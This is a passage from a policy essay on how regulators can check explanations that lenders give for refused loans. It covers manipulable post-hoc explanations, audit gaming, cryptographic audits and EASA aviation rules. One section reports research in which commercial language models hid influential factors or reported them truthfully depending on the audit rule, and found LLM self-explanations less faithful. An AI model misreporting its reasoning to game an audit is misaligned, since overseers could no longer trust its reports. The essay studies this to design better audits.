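Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, turn this freedom into an argument against relying on post-hoc explanations wherever the two sides want different things. A company that sells software for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, so it will look for the most helpful explanation. A bank that has refused a loan would rather not give the applicant grounds for a discrimination claim. The argument goes as follows:

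1. The law wants explanations so that people can trust decisions, contest them or do better next time. Only a true explanation serves these aims.
2. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision. Each technique has to assume which property of the model matters, such as how the score changes near the applicant's file or how she differs from a reference group.
3. The bank makes these assumptions. It chooses the technique, the settings, the exact form of the model and the reference data, and all four affect the explanation.
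4. An outsider can rule out absurd choices but can't show that one plausible choice is less correct than another, so the bank can give whichever plausible explanation suits it.
5. To check even that an explanation relates to the model, an examiner must be able to run the model. She could then test it for discrimination directly and ignore the explanation.

The third step has the best evidence. On the German Credit dataset, a public set of 1,000 borrowers, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The reasons also depended on the form of the model. Two diabetes models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give different reasons even for a patient on whom they agreed. For a typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked on one credit model also worked on another that reached the same decision. A bank could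 therefore change its reasons by switching to an equally accurate model, while still using the technique named in the law.

The second and fourth steps are less secure. Several explanations can be equally correct if the law leaves "reason" undefined, but if it defines a reason as something the refusal depended on, an inspector can show that some are false. This matters because, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, a lender that doesn't have to give faithful explanations could cite an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

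The fifth step is right about examiners but leaves out applicants. An examiner who suspects discrimination across thousands of loans should test the model herself. But an applicant whose income the bank recorded wrongly can't run the model and needs a letter explaining the decision. An examiner with access to the model can make these letters more trustworthy by checking a sample of them against it.

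Bordt and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated dealings change the incentives. Someone who explains a decision once has little reason to be truthful, while someone who will face the same questioner again could lose that person's trust by being untruthful. A bank may deal with an applicant only once, but it deals with its supervisor repeatedly, so it has more reason to be truthful with the supervisor.

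The paper recommends banning black boxes in favour of interpretable or otherwise constrained models when society is unwilling to give the firm any discretion. It says interpretable models are probably harder to manipulate, but notes that no known research had tested this. The bank's scorecard casts some doubt on this, because changing the background set alone switched the main reason from debt to income.

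### Performing well only on the test

Under an outcome rule, a bank can't defend a misleading letter by saying it used the right technique. It has to get a good result, but it might try to do so only when someone is measuring.

Volkswagen gamed emissions tests for its diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by using portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

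Explanations are harder to check than car emissions in most respects. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a car's exhaust without the manufacturer's help, but an applicant can't measure the faithfulness of a letter without the bank's model. Researchers also don't agree on a unit for faithfulness, whereas the units for emissions are settled. Volkswagen needed software that recognised the test, which is hard to explain innocently, while a bank can mislead people just by accepting a tool's default settings. Banks are easier to check in one respect, because an inspector can rerun last year's refusal exactly if the bank keeps the model and the file, whereas nobody can repeat a drive exactly.

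Online advertising provides a closer parallel. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's searchable advert library. Meta reportedly tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched to find scam adverts, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then returned fewer scam adverts, and Meta avoided the cost of vetting adverts systematically.

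A company that knows the test cases may have to falsify very little. In an example from the paper, an auditor sends a company 400 files, half from each of two groups, and compares the approval rates. The company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. In general, the number of changes it needs is at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

rounded up. If the test contains 380 men and 20 women, one changed answer can hide a gap of five points, which would take ten changes in a balanced test. Tests of explanations have the same weakness. If 94% of a bank's letters pass in a sample of 200, it only has to fix two of them to reach 95%.

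A bank that chooses the test population can inflate its reported accuracy without falsifying anything. Suppose 70% of its refusals are due to one obvious problem, and its letters explain 99% of these correctly. The other 30% involve several interacting factors, and the letters explain 70% of these correctly. The overall rate is about 90%, but the bank can report 99% if it tests only "typical" refusals.

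The auditor's plan for which factors to check can also reward concealment. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study language models that report how much each factor influenced their answer. To check a factor, an auditor replaces it several times and counts how often the answer changes. She can't check every factor, so she might concentrate on those the model reports as important.

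Suppose that replacing an applicant's job would reverse the decision half the time, and the auditor tries three replacements. The penalty is the squared difference between the reported influence and the measured one. Three trials can't come out at exactly half, so even an honest report of 0.5 gets an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.08. A report of 0 gets no penalty, because the auditor then doesn't check that factor. If she checked it anyway, a report of 0 would get an average penalty of about 0.33, which is higher than the honest report's.

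A bonus for each reported factor creates the opposite problem by rewarding the listing of factors that made no difference. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing some of the factors to check without regard to the report. When they explained the payoffs to five commercial language models, the models switched almost completely between hiding factors and reporting them truthfully as the audit rule changed. A supervisor who tests only the reasons in a bank's letters would create a similar incentive to leave reasons out.

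If the required outcome is that customers find the letters clear, a bank can have a language model write them. The letters will be fluent whether or not they give the real reasons for the decision, as with chains of thought. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would reverse a model's answer, on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The changes that language models named for their own answers worked 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for methods that used a separate explanation tool.

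*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) found that models with nearly perfect predictions can still have unstable or empty explanations, and proposes a single Trust Score that captures both defects. The score could help auditors compare tools, but if a law adopted it, firms would start optimising the score.

Process rules are the easiest to satisfy on paper. A bank that sets its own standard can choose a test it already passes and file the same result every year. A content rule has a similar weakness, because a list of four reasons looks complete no matter how the bank chose them.

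### Applicants who want to pass

Banks sometimes object that if they explain their models, applicants will learn to beat them. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) lists this fear among the reasons a company might hide the inputs it uses, along with protecting business secrets, avoiding bad publicity and concealing illegal discrimination. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these motives lies behind a vague letter.

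Whether the fear is justified depends on what applicants do with the information. Suppose a bank's model favours people with at least £1,000 in savings because only 30 of 1,000 such borrowers, or 3%, default. The bank then tells refused applicants that £1,000 in savings would have got them the loan.

Suppose 250 of them borrow the money from a relative for a week and reapply. If 12% of this group default, the bank has 60 defaults among 1,250 borrowers, or 4.8%. The input now predicts repayment less well. Suppose instead that the 250 save the money over a year, and the habit of saving and the financial cushion reduce their default rate to 4%. The overall rate is then 3.2%, and the bank has gained 250 customers who are good risks.

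Both groups changed the same input by the same amount, but real saving makes a person more likely to repay, while a borrowed balance only changes what the bank sees. The woman in the example from Hinns and colleagues got a raise and, two years later, got her loan. She had presumably become a safer borrower, even though the explanation she followed hid the discrimination.

The bank can often separate the two groups with better data, such as six months of statements. Some inputs are hard to fake, such as a repayment record held by a credit agency, and lying about income is fraud whatever the bank explains. The objection is stronger for an input that people can change easily and that has no effect on repayment, such as the browser they use. But a model that depends on such an input is fragile anyway, because it would stop working as soon as applicants found out about it.

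Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection, where a criminal who knew the exact threshold could stay just below it. Counterfactuals reveal the most because they give applicants a target, which also makes them the most useful to honest applicants. A regulator could let firms withhold thresholds in fraud cases while an authority sees the full explanation, much as the CJEU requires for trade secrets. For ordinary loans, the risk of gaming seems a poor reason to withhold explanations from everyone.

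### What applicants can check for themselves

Le Merrer and Trédan compare a company that explains its own decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason. They prove that someone who receives only one decision and its explanation can't rule out this kind of deception, because the company can always find an explanation that omits the forbidden reason and fits everything that person can see.

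Comparing cases can expose a false explanation. If the bouncer blames a man's white shoes and then admits someone else in white shoes, the shoes weren't the real reason. The equivalent for a bank is a pair of files that match on every permitted input but get different decisions. To measure how often such pairs occur, the researchers trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset. They replaced people's age, employment, sex and marital status, and status as a foreigner with those of other people in the data. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they replaced all of these, and in 0.27% when they replaced only sex and marital status.

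The paper estimates that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident that the company wasn't discriminating. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01, where p is the rate of changed decisions, gives lower figures of about 106 and 1,700. Either way, a bank is unlikely to let one person submit that many applications.

Customers could pool their decisions and explanations through a consumer group. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows why this rarely works for techniques such as LIME. To check one applicant's explanation, the group needs other people whose inputs fall within the small neighbourhood the explanation applies to. If that neighbourhood covers a tenth of the range of each input and people are spread evenly, it contains one person in ten when there is one input, but only one in ten billion when there are ten independent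 inputs.

One paper concludes that groups of users can't verify explanations of models with many inputs, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. The proof doesn't cover SHAP, which has no clear neighbourhood.

Explanations can still save an auditor work. *XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that they significantly reduced the average number of queries needed, although the theoretical benefit varied widely between methods. But the paper leaves auditing with incorrect explanations to future research, and an auditor who suspects a bank of misleading people can't assume its explanations are correct.

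### Inspection, recomputation and proof

At a minimum, an inspector needs to be able to run the model on files she chooses. Bordt and colleagues distinguish this from full access to the source code and training data, which would also let her check the settings, retrain the model and generate alternative explanations. They warn that a large system could take more staff to examine than an inspector has.

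Recomputation works best for checking a method rule. If the law specifies SHAP, the algorithm, the background set and the grouping of inputs, the inspector can recalculate the values for a random sample of refusals and compare them with the letters. If the algorithm uses random choices, the bank also has to keep the seeds. If the law specifies only SHAP, she can't tell whether a different result comes from a mistake or a permitted choice. Under an outcome rule, she would run the tests herself on refusals drawn from the bank's records.

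Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the company which cases the auditor checks. The company answers many more cases than the auditor needs, and a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval lets the auditor read some of the answers without revealing which. Since the company doesn't know which answers will be read, it has to falsify many more of them to hide the same gap.

The auditor also includes some cases whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she obtained them through the company's public service. If the company can't recognise these cases, her chance of catching it is

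1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

where m of the n answers in the test are false and she knows k of the true ones. With 20 known answers in a test of 400, she has about a 10% chance of noticing if two answers are false, and a 64% chance if 20 are. The paper works this out for approval rates, but an inspector could use the same approach to check explanations.

Some banks will object to giving outsiders access to a valuable model. A zero-knowledge proof could partly meet this objection because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* gives a 2025 example of software that decides whether a citizen is eligible for a benefit while keeping their income confidential.

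*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to LIME. The bank first publishes a code that commits it to one model without revealing the model's weights, so it can't use one model for decisions and another for explanations. With each decision, it sends a proof that it calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model. LIME's random choices depend on one number from the bank and another from the customer, so neither can steer the result. In tests, a proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, so a large model could require far more computation.

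The proof covers only the calculation. It doesn't show that LIME was a good choice or that the bank recorded the applicant's income correctly, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it can't catch a model trained to look harmless. The proof is most useful under a method rule, where the law already specifies the calculation. Under an outcome rule, a commitment could still show that the model the inspector tests is the one the bank uses for its decisions.

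Penalties determine whether any of these checks changes a bank's behaviour. Suppose a bank saves €2 million by not validating its explanations and thinks an inspector has a 10% chance of noticing. The fine has to exceed €20 million to deter the bank on financial grounds alone. If the chance of detection doubles, the threshold falls to €10 million.

The authority also has to prove a breach, which is easy if a bank used the wrong background set or named an input that its model doesn't have. It is much harder to prove that a letter wasn't "meaningful", so loose wording makes a penalty less likely as well as making the test easier to pass.

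All four kinds of rule need an inspector with access to the model, but they differ in what else they need:

| Kind of rule | How a firm can game it | What the inspector needs besides access |
|---|---|---|
| Method rule | Picks convenient settings, background data or groupings | Settings fixed in advance, and recomputation or a cryptographic proof |
| Content rule | Fills the list with convenient reasons | Tests of inputs that the list leaves out |
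| Outcome rule | Does well only on known or easy cases | Real cases that the firm didn't choose, and a definition precise enough to support a fine |
| Process rule | Picks a test it already passes | Power to reject the plan and repeat the tests independently |

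## How can a rule join a binding outcome to named methods?

A law can make an outcome binding and name a method that the authority accepts as one way of achieving it. A small bank can then copy the named method, while a bank with an unusual model can use another if it achieves the required outcome. US credit law does something like this with its equivalence clause, and the EU AI Act does it with harmonised standards. Aviation authorities publish acceptable means of compliance, which are optional ways of meeting a binding safety rule.

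| | Equivalence clause (US credit law) | Harmonised standard (AI Act) | Acceptable means of compliance (EU aviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the method | The regulator | European standards organisations, at the Commission's request | The aviation safety agency, drawing on industry standards |
| How it changes | The regulator amends its commentary | The organisations revise the standard and the Commission cites the new version | The agency issues a new decision, and the binding rule stays the same |
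| What an alternative has to match | The results of a named method | The requirements of the Act | The binding rule |
| Who has to show that it does | The lender, if it relies on the clause as a defence | The provider | The company that wants to use it |

The benchmark for an alternative matters most when models change. Under the American clause, an alternative is compared with the results of methods from 1982, which give no result for some modern models. A European provider or an airline compares its alternative with the requirement itself. This still works for a new kind of model only if someone can tell whether the model meets the requirement.

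The timing also differs. Under EU rules for air operators, an airline that departs from an acceptable means of compliance must show its authority that it still meets the binding rule, generally before it uses the alternative. The vendor of a credit model assesses itself, and an American lender may not learn whether its results are similar enough until an examiner or a court asks.

### An explainability objective and its suggested means

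The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs and publishes the acceptable means of compliance that accompany EU aviation law. Developers of aviation software normally trace each requirement to the code that implements it. This tracing fails for machine learning because the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic", according to *CoDANN II*, a report by EASA and the company Daedalean quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). EASA therefore wants other kinds of evidence, including explanations.

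EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper, sets objectives for AI systems and pairs many of them with "anticipated" means of compliance. Objective EXP-11 requires a system to present explanations "in a clear and unambiguous form" to people such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. Objective EXP-12 requires the explanations to be relevant, so that the recipient can use them "to assess the appropriateness of the decision / action as expected".

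The anticipated means for EXP-12 starts by repeating this test almost word for word, then suggests what an explanation could contain. Suppose an AI assistant recommends that a crew divert to another airport because of a storm:

| What EASA suggests including | What the crew might read |
|---|---|
| The goal | Land before fuel falls below the reserve |
| The assumptions and context of the training | Trained on European routes, with few severe storms |
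| The reasoning in this case, as a causal account or as steps and weights | The storm will reach the original airport before the aircraft does |
| The contextual elements it analysed | Wind, runway length, remaining fuel |
| Trade-offs | Less risk, but a higher cost to the airline |
| The sources of the data | Weather radar, updated ten minutes ago |

Only the third item might call for feature attribution, and a company can give a causal account there instead of weights. The suggested means is therefore closer to an optional rule about what an explanation contains than to a rule about which method produces it.

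The EASA paper covers techniques under another objective, EXP-03, which is for the company to identify and document its explanation methods. For neural networks that process images, the paper refers to methods in *CoDANN II*, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, and local approximation, which LIME also uses. EASA calls this material illustrative and expects it to change as research progresses.

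Objective EXP-17 requires the company to ensure its explanations are valid, which presumably includes being faithful. EASA suggests no means of showing this, although it suggests five for recording a system's data, down to crash-resistant memory on board the aircraft. Engineers have no agreed test of whether an explanation is faithful, though they do know how to specify a good log.

One air traffic project relies on human judgement instead. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which AI agents direct aircraft and display their plans in a format that controllers already use. Human assessors judge whether the explanations are valid as part of assessing how well the agents plan. They can also compare a plan with what the agent does next. A bank's refusal letter allows no such comparison because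 no further action follows the refusal.

EASA adjusts its demands to the situation. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand because lowering it affects the aircraft's performance, but in an emergency the explanation can come afterwards. A system that only improves what the crew can see, for example by detecting nearby aircraft better, needs no new explanation feature.

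### The 2025 proposal

The concept paper isn't binding, and EASA says it is not yet definitive guidance. On 10 November 2025 the agency published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives its full title, which shows a layered structure of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, with associated acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the section of the AI Act that contains Articles 11, 13 and 14. The Act's requirement for interpretable outputs would thus reach aviation through the industry's own safety rules.

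The proposal leaves companies a wide but limited choice of technology. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory team at the training company CAE describes the requirements as high-level and "technology-independent". EASA told the same publication that the proposal would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning while in use. Developers would have to train an updated model separately and introduce it through a documented change. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter limit. It considers systems unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control if nobody can understand or track how they make decisions.

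Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also drafted a new version of the concept paper that adds other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and systems that may operate with no human present. Aviation therefore offers a well-developed design for a combined rule, but no evidence yet of how well it works for AI explanations.

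### Why audits can make firms less explainable

A combined rule still depends on inspection, and inspection can give firms a reason to keep their models opaque. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model this as a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm's algorithm might do something harmful, such as discriminate. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm (x) and how likely it is to be free of misconduct (p). It tries to minimise

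C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

C is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be. Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because the firm can find its own mistakes more easily. The rest is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct, the chance of an audit (m), the chance that the audit detects the misconduct (η), and the fine (F). The regulator chooses how often to audit, weighing the cost of audits against the harm they prevent.

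Explainability makes compliance cheaper but can also make misconduct easier to detect. Suppose a bank's model has a 20% chance of being discriminatory, the regulator audits a quarter of banks, and the fine is €10 million. An audit detects discrimination 20% of the time if the model is opaque and 80% of the time if it is explainable. The expected fine is then €100,000 for the opaque model and €400,000 for the explainable one. If explainability has no other costs, the bank is better off with the explainable model only if it saves more than €300,000 in internal checks.

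A larger fine may not help. If the fine is €20 million, the opaque model lowers the bank's expected fines by €600,000. Even a bank that would save €500,000 on its checks by giving up the model would therefore keep it, unless the threat of the fine led the bank to reduce the discrimination.

The results depend on what the regulator can observe. It never sees how much effort a firm puts into compliance. If it also can't see how explainable the algorithm is before an audit, it has to audit all firms at the same rate. Lambin and Raizonville call this technology-neutral regulation, a narrower idea than a law that leaves the choice of technique open. Under this kind of regulation, firms invest in explainability only if it lowers their compliance costs by more than it raises their expected fines.

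In the alternative regime, firms must disclose how explainable their algorithms are, and the regulator can adjust its audits in response. If explainability does not affect audit quality, disclosure always increases explainability and compliance. The regulator expects firms with explainable algorithms to behave well and audits them less, which rewards them. But if audits work much better on explainable algorithms, the regulator may concentrate on firms that use them because it is more likely to catch violations. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism". When explainability also does little to reduce compliance costs and the fine is small, disclosure leads firms to make their algorithms less explainable and to comply less.

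Where audits discourage explainability, the paper suggests either abandoning them or setting a minimum standard for it. Abandoning audits would leave refusal letters unchecked, so a minimum standard makes more sense for loans. The regulator should also commit to an inspection rate that doesn't rise when a model is easy to inspect.

Lambin and Raizonville assume that the regulator has to prove misconduct. They note that making firms prove their innocence would "strongly enhance" the incentive to be explainable, which favours making a lender show that its alternative method works. These conclusions are theoretical and have no supporting data. Lambin and Raizonville model explainability as a single number, and they acknowledge that a regulator would have to define and measure it before setting a minimum.

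### A sample rule for the refused applicant

The rule below combines these ideas for consumer loans. The figures in the test come from the checks suggested earlier for credit models, and a regulator would have to try out the figures before adopting them.

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A lender that refuses a loan shall tell the applicant the four factors on which the refusal most depended, or all of them if there are fewer, with the value it recorded for each, so that she can correct or contest them. |
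| Test | Replacing the named factors with those of a typical applicant at the pass mark shall achieve at least 90% of the improvement that the best list of the same length would achieve. At least 95% of the lender's letters shall pass. |
| Safe harbour | A lender whose model only adds points for facts the applicant can check meets the test if it compares her points with the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, and names the factors on which she falls furthest short. |
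| Equivalence clause | A lender may use any other method once it has shown the authority, on refusals that the authority selects, that its letters pass the test. It shall do so again after any significant change to the model. |
| Expiry date | The safe harbour ends on 31 December 2031. The authority shall review it and announce by the end of 2029 whether it will renew it. |
| Inspector access | The lender shall keep each version of the model, its settings and the applicants' files for five years, and let an inspector run the model on any file. A letter fails the test if the lender can't reproduce the decision. |

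Suppose the applicants who narrowly passed the bank's scorecard earn £44,000 and owe £8,000 on average. The refused applicant earns £30,000 and owes £12,000. She scores 28 points less than they do on income and 12 less on debt, which accounts for the whole 40-point gap to the pass mark. Her letter would name both factors and give the two figures.

A lender in the safe harbour always passes the test. On an additive scorecard, replacing an applicant's value on a factor raises the score by exactly the applicant's shortfall on that factor, so no other list of four factors would raise the score more than the four with the largest shortfalls.

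Unlike the American equivalence clause, this one compares an alternative with the test rather than with the named method, so the authority can reach an answer even when factors interact. For the applicant who lost 40 points because she had both a new account and rising balances, replacing either factor restores all 40. The test also replaces all the named factors together, so it can detect a penalty that disappears only when two problems are both removed.

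### Trial one: the lender switches to a language model

The bank replaces its scorecard with a language model that reads the whole application file. It immediately loses the safe harbour because the new model doesn't add points. The required outcome and the test still apply, so the bank must show that its letters pass the test before it uses the model to refuse anyone.

The test requires a lot of computing but is possible in principle. If the bank sorts the contents of the file into 12 factors, there are 495 possible lists of four. The model's answer may vary, so the bank runs each altered file 20 times and uses the share of approvals as the score. At one run per second, testing one letter takes almost three hours. Twenty runs are also too few to enforce a 90% margin, since a file that the model approves 90% of the time could easily get anywhere from 16 to 20 approvals. The bank would have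 to run the test several hundred times for each of the most promising lists.

The altered files are a bigger problem, because every document in them has to fit the replaced values. The authority would also have to approve how the bank groups the contents into factors.

If the bank can't solve these problems, the rule in effect bans it from letting the language model make the decision, but the bank finds out before it refuses anyone. Its competitors find out too if the authority publishes its decisions. If the bank instead divided the work as Leonelli proposes, with a scorecard making the decision, it would be back in the safe harbour, and the values recorded in the letter would help the applicant notice if the model had misread her payslip.

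### Trial two: the lender is hostile

Suppose a lender doesn't want its letters to mention customers' neighbourhoods. It could hide the neighbourhood inside an index, but then it would not qualify for the safe harbour, because applicants can't check an index.

The lender could also exploit the 10% tolerance. Suppose an applicant falls short by 12 points on neighbourhood and by 11, 10, 10 and 9 on four other factors. The best list of four factors recovers 43 points. A list without neighbourhood recovers 40, or 93% of the best, and passes. If her shortfall on neighbourhood were 22 points, the same list would reach only 75% and fail. The lender can therefore hide a factor that is nearly tied with others, but not one that dominates.

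An inspector can catch this by looking at many letters together. If the neighbourhood belongs in the best list for 200 of 300 applicants but only 20 letters mention it, the omissions are unlikely to be due to chance. The rule should therefore also forbid lenders from systematically leaving out the same factor.

Access to the model, refusals chosen by the authority and cryptographic commitments limit most other tricks. A lender also gains little from losing its records, since a letter it can't reproduce counts as a failure. But a hostile lender could still write an accurate letter that buries the reasons in small print, so the authority would have to test the letter on readers as well.

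### Trial three: the regulator has few technical staff

An authority with four technical employees can't study every lender's model. It doesn't have to for lenders in the safe harbour, because an inspector can check the subtraction with a spreadsheet. Most of the skilled work concerns lenders that chose another method, and those lenders must produce the evidence themselves.

The authority needs to choose a suitable sample size and limit on failures. If it examines 59 letters and allows no failures, a lender whose letters are right 99% of the time fails the inspection about 45% of the time. If it examines 300 letters and allows up to eight failures, that lender passes more than 99% of the time, while a lender whose letters are right 95% of the time passes only about 3% of the time. For a model with 30 factors, a computer doing 1,000 runs a second could test all 300 letters in under two and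 a half hours.

Suppose there are 200 lenders and the staff can inspect 20 a year, chosen at random. A lender then has a 41% chance of at least one inspection in five years. It must keep its records for five years, so the inspector can examine old letters too. Because the inspection rate is fixed, a lender with a clear model doesn't attract extra inspections.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and "what may need independent assessment". A financial regulator could likewise send difficult models to outside testers. It should choose the testers itself and bill the lender, since a tester the lender picks has a reason to be lenient. The rule would still fail if nobody at the regulator could understand the testers' report.

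### Objections and replies

Small firms may object that they want certainty rather than a percentage to meet. The safe harbour gives that certainty to firms that use ordinary scorecards, and the expiry clause gives them two years' notice of any change. A small lender that buys a more complex model is in a harder position. The authority could approve a vendor's method once and let the vendor's customers rely on that approval, as long as they use the model unchanged. It could also require less evidence where less is at stake, as EASA recommends for aviation.

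Another objection is that a safe harbour becomes a mandate in practice. Once lawyers know that the authority accepts one method, few will advise a client to pay for proof that another works. Removing the named method would not prevent this, because SHAP became customary in banking without any safe harbour. The expiry date at least forces the authority to reconsider its choice, though it may renew the method out of habit. A more serious risk is that lenders keep simple scorecards just to stay in the safe harbour, even where a more accurate model would let them lend to more people who would repay.

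Standards also tend to arrive late. EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021, but the dedicated industry standard, ED-324, was still in development in mid-2026, with a target of December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. The AI Act's harmonised standards are late too. Delay is less of a problem under a combined rule than under a method rule because the outcome applies from the start, but firms have to find their own way of meeting it until the standards are ready.

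Authorities can use provisional documents in the meantime. EASA can apply its concept paper to an individual certification project before the general rules exist. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's framework to fill a gap in the existing specifications for small aeroplanes. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) is one published starting point, and it matches explanation methods to what different groups need from them.

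Critics also worry that industry dominates the committees that write standards. In aviation, the circle of experts is small. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the obstacles to certifying systems that use machine learning. Of its 28 main contributors, 16 worked for companies such as Airbus, Thales and Renault, and most of the rest worked for the French defence procurement agency or research institutes. Some members of the group also sat on the committee responsible for the industry's AI standard, and the EASA official who wrote the concept paper was among the reviewers.

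Delseny and colleagues argue that new certification practices have to come from the engineers and data scientists who build these systems. This is reasonable for calculation methods, since outsiders would probably write ones that don't work. But pilots and manufacturers both want the aircraft to land safely, whereas a lender and a refused applicant may want different things from a refusal letter. An industry committee could therefore propose methods for the safe harbour, and the authority could test them on real refusals before accepting them. The authority should set the 90% and 95% thresholds itself, after hearing from consumer groups, because those numbers determine how much a lender may leave out.
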